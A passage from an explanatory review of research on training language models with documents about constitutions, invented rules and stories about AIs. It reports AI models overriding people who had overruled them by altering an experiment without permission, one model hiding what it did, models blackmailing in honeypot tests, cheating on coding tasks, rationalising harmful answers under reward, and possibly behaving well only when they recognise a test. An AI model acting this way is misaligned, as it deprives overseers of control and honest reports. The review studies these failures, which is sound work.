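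They also ran a test closer to the one missing from Anthropic's ablation. They trained one model on advice that took animal suffering into account, and another on versions that kept the practical recommendation but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. On new questions, the model trained on the original advice expressed more concern for animals. This result was close to guaranteed, because a judge scored the answers for concern, which was missing from the altered training text. It doesn't show that reasons change what a model recommends.

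In their experiments, the small model picked up the intended traits more strongly when GPT-4.1 rewrote the replies than when the small model rewrote them itself, but it also lost more of its ability on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Anthropic probably avoided much of this problem by using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data for Sonnet 4. If a developer has a different company's model add the reasons to its old chats, the model it trains may lose more ability.

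*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides the main evidence against the importance of reasons. The researchers wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included being honest, avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. One gave no reasons. Another said the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them. The last derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on documents about each constitution, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning graded by a judge.

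The models learned the reasons they were taught. When asked to explain a choice, one cited its constitution and another cited American interests. But the reasons made little difference to honesty, to harmful behavior or to how well the models kept to the rules under later training that rewarded breaking them. Each constitution was used in only one training run, so random variation could have hidden a modest difference, and few people would find American interests a compelling reason to avoid harm.

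These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Khursheed and colleagues varied a constitution's justification for its rules, while the Anthropic team varied how much ethical thinking the assistant does about a particular case. In all three of Khursheed and colleagues' versions, the example answers came from a model told to consider the constitution as it reasoned, so even the model whose constitution gave no reasons practiced applying its rules to cases. Perhaps this practice helps more than the justification does, but nobody has tested this directly.

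### Documents about the constitution

The documents are a better test of description. Anthropic says Claude's constitution explains both the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues expected documents about the constitution to help for three reasons. The documents would teach the principles behind good advice, as the advice data seemed to. They would also give the model a detailed picture of Claude's character, so that later examples of a few traits might bring out the rest, much as rubber-duck explanations brought out Ducky's other trait. Finally, they would change what the model had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

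The method resembles the one Wang and colleagues used for false facts, with the constitution in place of the universe context and a final step that filtered out documents inconsistent with the constitution. In the prompts, Anthropic asked for documents that varied in tone, including some that criticized the constitution, and prohibited invented claims about the wider world.

The most useful documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The team thinks such discussion, unlike a document that only prescribes, lets the model explore the details. If so, a consumer column debating whether the shop's headphone rule is fair might teach the rule better than another copy of the memo.

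The team also prompted a base model with the constitution to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by the constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehavior on the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or any of the other tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding this set to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. The team doesn't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

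A large collection of constitution documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The comparison model had the same generic chat training but no documents, so the documents caused the drop. The drop was the combined effect of descriptions and demonstrations in document form, because the stories were demonstrations with reasons in the narration, and the instructions for the other documents allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations.

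Ranking documents against advice data from these figures would also be a mistake. Three million tokens of advice data reduced Sonnet 4's average on three tests from 22% to about 1%. The documents, with roughly a hundred times as much text, reduced a much less finished model's rate from 65% to 19% on blackmail alone. The team's impression is that principles can work better than examples and that using both works best. Their data support the second claim more than the first.

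### The same content in two formats

In the comparison of formats from Section 1, documents about the constitution taught its content better than chats made from the same text, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The documents did better whether they described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, how Claude tends to behave in practice, or what Claude prefers.

The team suspects that chats full of unfamiliar claims teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Slocum and colleagues' finding about masking is another possible explanation, but it fits less well here because nearly all of the document's content is in the assistant's reply, and masking would exclude only the question from the loss.

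Kutasov and colleagues list this among the results they do not fully understand. Some outside evidence suggests that the two formats have different strengths. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) studied how well models absorb new texts for a reading comprehension test. It found that using more data, or a stronger model to write the data, affects results differently for synthetic documents and question-answer pairs, and it recommends training on both. The paper studied knowledge, so it provides little evidence about which format better changes conduct.

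The team also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models with better factual recall tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less, which the team takes as a sign that the models had partly internalized the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could have improved recall and reduced blackmail separately. Models' answers about what Claude thinks also continued to differ from their answers about what they think themselves, even in Opus 4.5 and after training on good chats about values. The same failure in the shop would be an assistant that can describe exactly what the shop's assistant does but doesn't quite identify as that assistant.

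### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes late in training and could erase what a model learned from the documents. To check, the team prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model. One had only generic chat and agent training. The other three trained on the constitution documents and then on either the generic data, good examples of harmless behavior or good answers about Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed better behaved throughout, on the honeypots, the constitution questions and the broader assessment.

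The reinforcement learning used tasks that target harmlessness, so it rewarded behavior similar to what the documents described. The documents' effects can survive such training more easily than training that rewards conflicting behavior. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks where cheating is rewarded.

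Khursheed and colleagues tested the harder case. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as math problems, and after 60 steps of training its rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%. Models that had learned a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and caught up by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the increase, but the rate still reached 65%. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned a constitution reasoned that its rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers, so a model that has learned to reason about its rules can evidently use that skill to get around them.

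The effects of constitution training lasted better on behavior that the new training did not reward. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on a different set of short text tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's gains may have lasted because its reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behavior.

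Anthropic also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the harmless-behavior tasks used in reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful and the user's request stayed the same, but misbehavior on the honeypots fell somewhat faster. The assistant was still only chatting in these tasks, so they included no demonstrations of good behavior as an agent. The shop might get a similar benefit by varying the setting of its refund chats as well as the products in them.

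### How far the results reach

Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 scored zero on the blackmail test except Sonnet 4.5, which scored a fraction of a percent. Anthropic changed much else about its training over the same period, so these scores do not show what the documents or the advice data contributed. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have read about the test in pretraining.

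Models still misbehave in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI lab as research agents that had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds and been overruled. Five Claude models, run 20 times each, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs. They told the team every time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid what it had done in 11 of its 20 runs. The researchers refined this scenario against a few models, including Opus 4.5, until it produced failures, so the rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use. These results show that a model can score zero on blackmail and still override the people it works for when it thinks it has a good reason.

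All of the Anthropic results come from one developer's models, training data and tests. The team warns that other developers' results may depend on details it hasn't documented, and that it has no systematic evidence about much larger models. It also can't explain why reinforcement learning improved factual recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers. The experiments also don't show whether a model can follow a rule it has only read about while its examples concern other rules, because any rule in the constitution could appear in both the documents and the examples.

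## Rules that are described but not demonstrated, and examples that contradict them

Anthropic's experiments left open what a model does with a rule it has only read about. Baines and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by inventing a workplace with a short set of written rules. They generated the examples with a program, which let them choose which rules the examples would show and how many examples would break the rules. Their results are much less encouraging than Anthropic's.

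### Two ways to pick a crew

In the fictional Veyrassa Sea Circuit, an AI clerk assigns a crew to each trading run on a list. The clerk might follow either of two policies. Under the profit rule, it hires the crew with the lowest total quote, because the payment for each run is fixed in advance.

The Qalvori charter assigns runs without regard to price. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs this week, and it holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last run, then the most deferrals this quarter, and finally the lowest registry rank. Any of these seven clauses can decide between crews.

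One of the training examples offers a five-day run for three sailors, with difficulty 4 and a payment of 700 coins. All five crews have the required specialty. Each charges a fee to set out, a daily rate per sailor and a supplement for the specialty, so Kest's total is

40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins.

| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 510 |
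| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 890 |

Kest gets the job under the charter because it is the only crew with enough skill. It also gets the job under the profit rule because it is the cheapest, so the example fits both policies. If Uvara cuts its fee for setting out from 235 coins to 100, its quote falls to 375, and it gets the job under the profit rule, while Kest still gets it under the charter. Baines and colleagues produced their conflicting cases by changing the prices in this way.

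Language models wrote documents for each policy, in 68 formats such as manuals, audit reports and memos. About half of the documents work through a case, and the rest only discuss the practice. A base model was trained first on the documents for one policy, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then on general chat data, and finally on 8,192 dispatch examples. Their replies were typically one line, such as "Assignment: R328=Kest". A control model was trained on ordinary text in place of the documents. The tests used new cases in which the two policies give different answers.

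The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters. In the main runs, it trained on 47.5 million tokens of documents repeated four times, for a total of 190 million tokens.

### How far 164 examples go

When every training example fit both policies, GLM-4.5-Air usually followed the policy its documents described. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. The control chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest crew 55%. All three had trained on the same examples, so this is strong evidence that reading about a rule can determine which policy a model follows when its examples fit more than one.

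The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant followed the opposite policy. The charter model chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, but still chose it more often than the charter's crew (38%).

The team also added 164 examples that agreed with the documents. The table gives the share of choices that followed the charter. The two larger models trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and the smallest trained on 50 million.

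| Training | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 22% | 43% | 37% |
| Charter documents, then ambiguous examples | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| No charter documents, 164 examples favor the charter | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| Charter documents, 164 examples favor the charter | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| No charter documents, 164 examples favor profit | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Charter documents, 164 examples favor profit | 9% | 5% | 13% |

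In the smallest model, 164 well-chosen examples had as much effect as 50 million tokens of documents. The examples run from 300 to 1,200 tokens each, but in the last stage the model learned to predict only the replies, which are about 2% of that text, or 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in total. When the examples favored profit, having read the charter made almost no difference. Increasing GLM-4.5-Air's documents to a billion tokens raised its score after the contrary examples only from 13% to 17%.

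Giving up the charter here isn't necessarily a mistake. As in the earlier odds calculation, only the 164 informative examples bear on which policy is right, and they all favor profit. But the documents also lost most of their effect when the informative examples were evenly split, with 10% of the data favoring the charter, 10% favoring profit and 80% neutral. Real data is often mixed like this because the people who produced it disagreed or made errors.

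The contrary examples also made the model sensitive to price. In the tests above, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When Baines and colleagues varied that ratio, models trained on charter documents and ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew however expensive it became. After the 164 profit examples, they chose it less often as its price rose.

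The two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, with and without contrary examples, gave nearly the same answers when the team questioned them, although one followed the charter 90% of the time at work and the other 13%. The team gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the seven clauses and asked how they would pick a crew. To see whether the charter's rules leaked into other subjects, the team asked how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. They also asked whether a supplier whose orders had been canceled twice should get the next one under a fairness policy when another supplier was cheaper.

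Prompting Gemma 3 27B at test time to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter, mentioned only by name, produced no significant improvement either. Only pasting in the charter's full text did. Adding charter language such as "Registry precedence preserved" to the replies in a smaller model's training examples had no strong effect. Such phrases are the same whichever crew wins, unlike the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's explained replies, which addressed the specific case.

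If the shop has 5,000 old chats, 2% is 100 chats, which might come from one lenient employee who refunded opened headphones. An assistant trained on the shop's chats might recite the memo perfectly and still grant the refund. The owner should search the chats for headphones before training, because asking the assistant about its policy afterwards may not reveal the problem.

### Two clauses that no example showed

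The next experiment removed the conflict. All 8,192 examples now followed the charter in cases where the two policies disagree, so they were clear evidence for it over the other policy. But none of them depended on two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, which appeared only in the documents.

One training document includes a case that such a clause decides. Four crews tie on runs this year and on days since their last run. Pearltide has four deferrals this quarter and registry rank 104, and Foxstar has two deferrals and rank 12. Under the charter, Pearltide goes because it has more deferrals. A model that had learned only the clauses in the examples would ignore deferrals and choose Foxstar by its registry rank.

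Both the control and the charter-trained models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the charter documents added nothing there. On cases that depended on the other two clauses, training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

GLM's gain of 34 points is substantial for a rule that no later example showed, and it fits the argument that a model will apply a described rule to cases the examples didn't cover. But a clerk that applies a clause half the time can't be trusted with it. Nothing in the examples counted against the two clauses, so the shortfall is harder to excuse than the collapse after contrary examples. The model could evidently recall them, since a GLM model trained on the same documents listed all seven clauses when asked how it picks a crew.

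Gemma's gain of 11 points could be noise, because each condition had only one training run. On the main test, Gemma 3 27B's controls chose the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time, even though they differed only in how much ordinary text they had trained on.

### Documents without worked cases

Demonstration may account for much of even the 53%, because half of the charter documents contained worked cases. One of them, the story of Pearltide, is close to a training example with the right answer filled in, since the model learns to predict text.

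To separate the two, Baines and colleagues replaced every worked case about the two undemonstrated clauses with the same number of tokens of discussion. They report that the gain from the documents was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B. This could mean either that the gain was multiplied by those numbers or that it fell by those fractions.

| | With worked cases | If multiplied by the factor | If cut by that fraction |
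|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (control 19%) | 53% | about 44% | about 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B (control 26%) | 37% | about 30% | about 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported factors. The models did worse without worked cases under either reading of those factors, but the choice of reading matters a great deal for GLM. If the gain was multiplied by 0.73, most of it came from description.

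In a second experiment, this time with Gemma 3 12B, the team removed the worked cases for all seven clauses and returned to ambiguous examples and the main test. The control followed the charter 22% of the time, compared with 65% for the model trained on the full set of documents and 37% for the model trained on discussion alone. Removing the cases eliminated about two thirds of the gain over the control, leaving 15 points. Neither version improved much on the two undemonstrated clauses.

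The discussion documents also mixed description with demonstration. The instructions for writing them allowed short illustrations, and the sample memo on deferrals names two crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one, and explains that the clerk must prefer the higher number before it looks at the registry. Text that only stated the rule might have had less effect. But an owner writing a memo would probably include such illustrations, so the effect of the mixed version is more useful to know.

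### Rewards in place of examples

In the experiments so far, the last stage of training showed the model the right assignment. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but the cases were still ambiguous, so an assignment that followed either policy earned the reward.

For this they used Gemma 4 26B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and applied the changes learned from the documents to the finished chat model. Supervised examples worked less well than before. The charter model chose the charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 34%, which doesn't match its full results.) With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

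When the model reasoned in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before any reinforcement learning, and 256 training steps reduced that advantage slightly. The model often used the charter to narrow down the candidates, sometimes quoting phrases found only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew. The team can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

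One possible reason is that the grafted charter model already leaned toward profit before any dispatch training, when it chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (32% against 26%). Neither the reward nor a supervised example can correct that lean on ambiguous cases, so it doesn't fully explain why supervised training preserved more of the documents' effect.

### A programming language that doesn't exist

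The second setting is "Python 4", a fictional successor to the programming language Python. Every line ends in two semicolons, functions can't return values, the programmer allocates memory by hand, and lists count from 1. The later training examples demonstrated these four rules. Another four appeared only in the documents: multiplying nested lists with the @ sign, writing AND and OR in capitals, putting underscores in large numbers, and using a negative index to leave an item out. The documents also included some absurd history, such as a public apology by Python's creator for an operator in Python 3.

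The team tested each rule with problems that called for it and counted how often the model used it.

| Share of problems where the model used the rule | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Demonstrated rules, Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Demonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| Rules only in the documents, Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
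| Rules only in the documents, Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Rules only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The results in the first column support training on documents. Before it had seen any Python 4 chat examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the language's rules on about three quarters of the problems, while a control that hadn't trained on the documents almost never used them. Larger models also did better, but they had trained on more documents. When all three models trained on the same 40 million tokens, the largest had no advantage on the rules that were only in the documents.

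Surprisingly, the lower half of the table shows that the more examples a model trained on, the less it used the four undemonstrated rules, even though the examples never contradicted them. Baines and colleagues offer no firm explanation. One possibility is that the model learned to write ordinary Python with four changes, because that is what the examples looked like. It had read vastly more ordinary Python than Python 4, and the examples may have made it revert to ordinary Python wherever they didn't show a change. The same could happen to the headphone exception if the shop trained the assistant on thousands of chats about other products.

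As training went on, the models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used an undemonstrated rule, but nearly all of their solutions were workarounds, such as multiplying two tables of numbers with nested loops instead of the @ sign. The team at first mistook the rising scores for a sign that the models had learned the rules. Similarly, an assistant that passed every question about headphones to a manager would avoid wrong refunds without having learned the exception.

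The team also trained Gemma 4 31B with reinforcement learning on Python 4 problems, letting it write out its reasoning and run code with a tool. This time its use of the undemonstrated rules rose but leveled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated ones passed 70%.

### Repeating an earlier success

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reported a more favorable result. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples. They found that the models could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. Baines and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with six open models. The documents linked liking cream cheese to either affordable food or America, and the examples showed an assistant that likes cream cheese.

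A model can end up more pro-American in this experiment for two reasons. The documents may make it so directly, whatever happens later. Or they may change what it learns from the cheese examples, which is what the argument for describing rules first requires. To measure the second effect, let T be the strength of the trait and compute

[T(documents, examples) − T(examples)] − [T(documents) − T(neither)].

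The first bracket is the documents' effect in models that also trained on the examples, and the second is their effect in models that did not. If the documents raise the trait by 0.2 in both cases, the result is zero, meaning the examples did not change the documents' effect. Hahm and colleagues' rubber-duck character would easily pass this test, since the documents alone never produced the second trait.

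Among the cream cheese models, six of twelve combinations of model and value showed a clearly positive effect, a seventh barely did, and five showed no clear effect. The largest effect, 0.199, was for affordability in Mistral's Nemo, whose effect for America was almost zero (0.010). Three of the models expressed stronger pro-American views when trained on the America documents without the cheese examples than with them.

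The other replication tested for harmful acts by models working as agents, the problem Anthropic studied. After training on examples of good behavior, Qwen2.5-32B still misbehaved in 44% of tests, but in only 6% if it had first been trained on documents about its specification. When 2% of the good examples were replaced with bad ones, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. At 20% bad examples, the document-trained model misbehaved in 67% of tests, as often as before either kind of training. A second model, Qwen3-32B, was less sensitive, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

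So documents offered real protection here, unlike in the dispatch office, where the charter-trained model fell nearly to the level of the control. The other 98% of the examples probably account for some of the difference, since they showed good behavior here but were neutral in the dispatch office.

Li and colleagues had reported that bad examples did less damage. But their curve starts at about 50% misbehavior with no bad examples, while another result in the same paper gives 5% for that condition. Baines and colleagues retested the released model and got 3%. They point out that a curve that starts near the ceiling has little room to rise.

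### Stories about good and bad AIs

OpenAI, with far more computing power, also had trouble making midtraining work. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, scaled up the method of Tice and colleagues with a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations, and another trained on as many documents describing AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

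Unlike the charter documents, these are mostly demonstrations in document format, by characters other than the model. In one story outline, an AI named Astra checks code written by a companion AI and must choose between deception and telling the truth. The outline doesn't state a rule for the reader's conduct or claim that OpenAI's model is like Astra. A model could learn from such documents how fictional AIs behave without connecting that to itself.

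The effect faded as the tests moved away from the training text:

- On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the stories, the copies ranked as expected, with the well-behaved AIs' copy first, the untreated copy second and the badly behaved AIs' copy last. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller again on questions taken from a textbook.
- On seven sets of chat tests, the two trained copies scored about the same except on two. The copy trained on good AIs did better when tempted to blackmail someone. The copy trained on bad AIs did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being.
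- On agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

Both trained copies matched or beat the untreated copy on every chat test. The behavior in the stories probably doesn't explain this, since the two sets of stories showed opposite behavior. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment, whichever behavior they show, make the subject more prominent for the model. On tests that did not resemble the stories, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the stories did. The company notes that it tried only one kind of document, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that some models may behave better only because they recognize that they are being tested.

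A member of the team that wrote the original stories replied that the result was better than it looked. Differences between the copies on the multiple-choice tests had survived heavy reinforcement learning, and scores had improved in chat and on some agent tests that the stories covered more directly. The team had spent only about three days making the dataset, to answer a narrow question, and expected better documents to have more effect in agent tests.

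However, the reply concedes the main point, which is that going from descriptive documents to agent tasks is harder and that most of the effect probably came from making the topic salient, not from giving the model a particular character. The improvement in chat is therefore weak evidence about whether models take on the behavior they read about.

### Why Anthropic's documents did better

Anthropic's constitution documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and their advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. The amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic did better, since its largest collection had 350 million tokens, OpenAI used 340 million, and Baines and colleagues used up to 250 million tokens repeated four times.

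The results also conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail is one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI found a clear difference between good and bad stories, and the good stories helped there. Some disagreement remains, because OpenAI found no consistent benefit across many other tests, while Anthropic's documents improved a broader automated assessment.

The content of the documents is a likely cause. Anthropic's were about Claude, the model it was training, and mixed stories with discussion of a detailed set of values. Many of those values, such as honesty and not harming people, are also familiar from pretraining. Slocum and colleagues found that models take up claims more easily when the claims already seem likely. The charter's order of tie-breaks is arbitrary, and a model can't have seen it before. The headphone exception is an intermediate case, since many real shops have one.

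The training that followed the documents also differed. Anthropic's later training was consistent with its documents, and Baines and colleagues also found that documents help under that condition. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to the stories, and the rewards in the dispatch office favored neither the charter nor profit. But neutral training does not always erase what a model learned from documents. Tice and colleagues found that safety training narrowed the gap between their models, and that later harmless fine-tuning moved the models back toward their earlier behavior, so the effects of what they had read early on outlasted the chat training.

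Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three families of open models, mostly with one run per condition, and that their one main setting is far simpler than real work. They deliberately kept the general chat training short, at about a tenth of the usual amount for the open model they copied it from. They built their recipe from published methods and expect that the large AI companies have better ones.

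A company with a better training recipe could settle some of this by repeating the test of undemonstrated clauses on its own constitution. It would choose one clause, remove from the training data every story, sample conversation and chat that shows an assistant following it, and keep only the text that explains it. Kutasov and colleagues report no such test for Claude.
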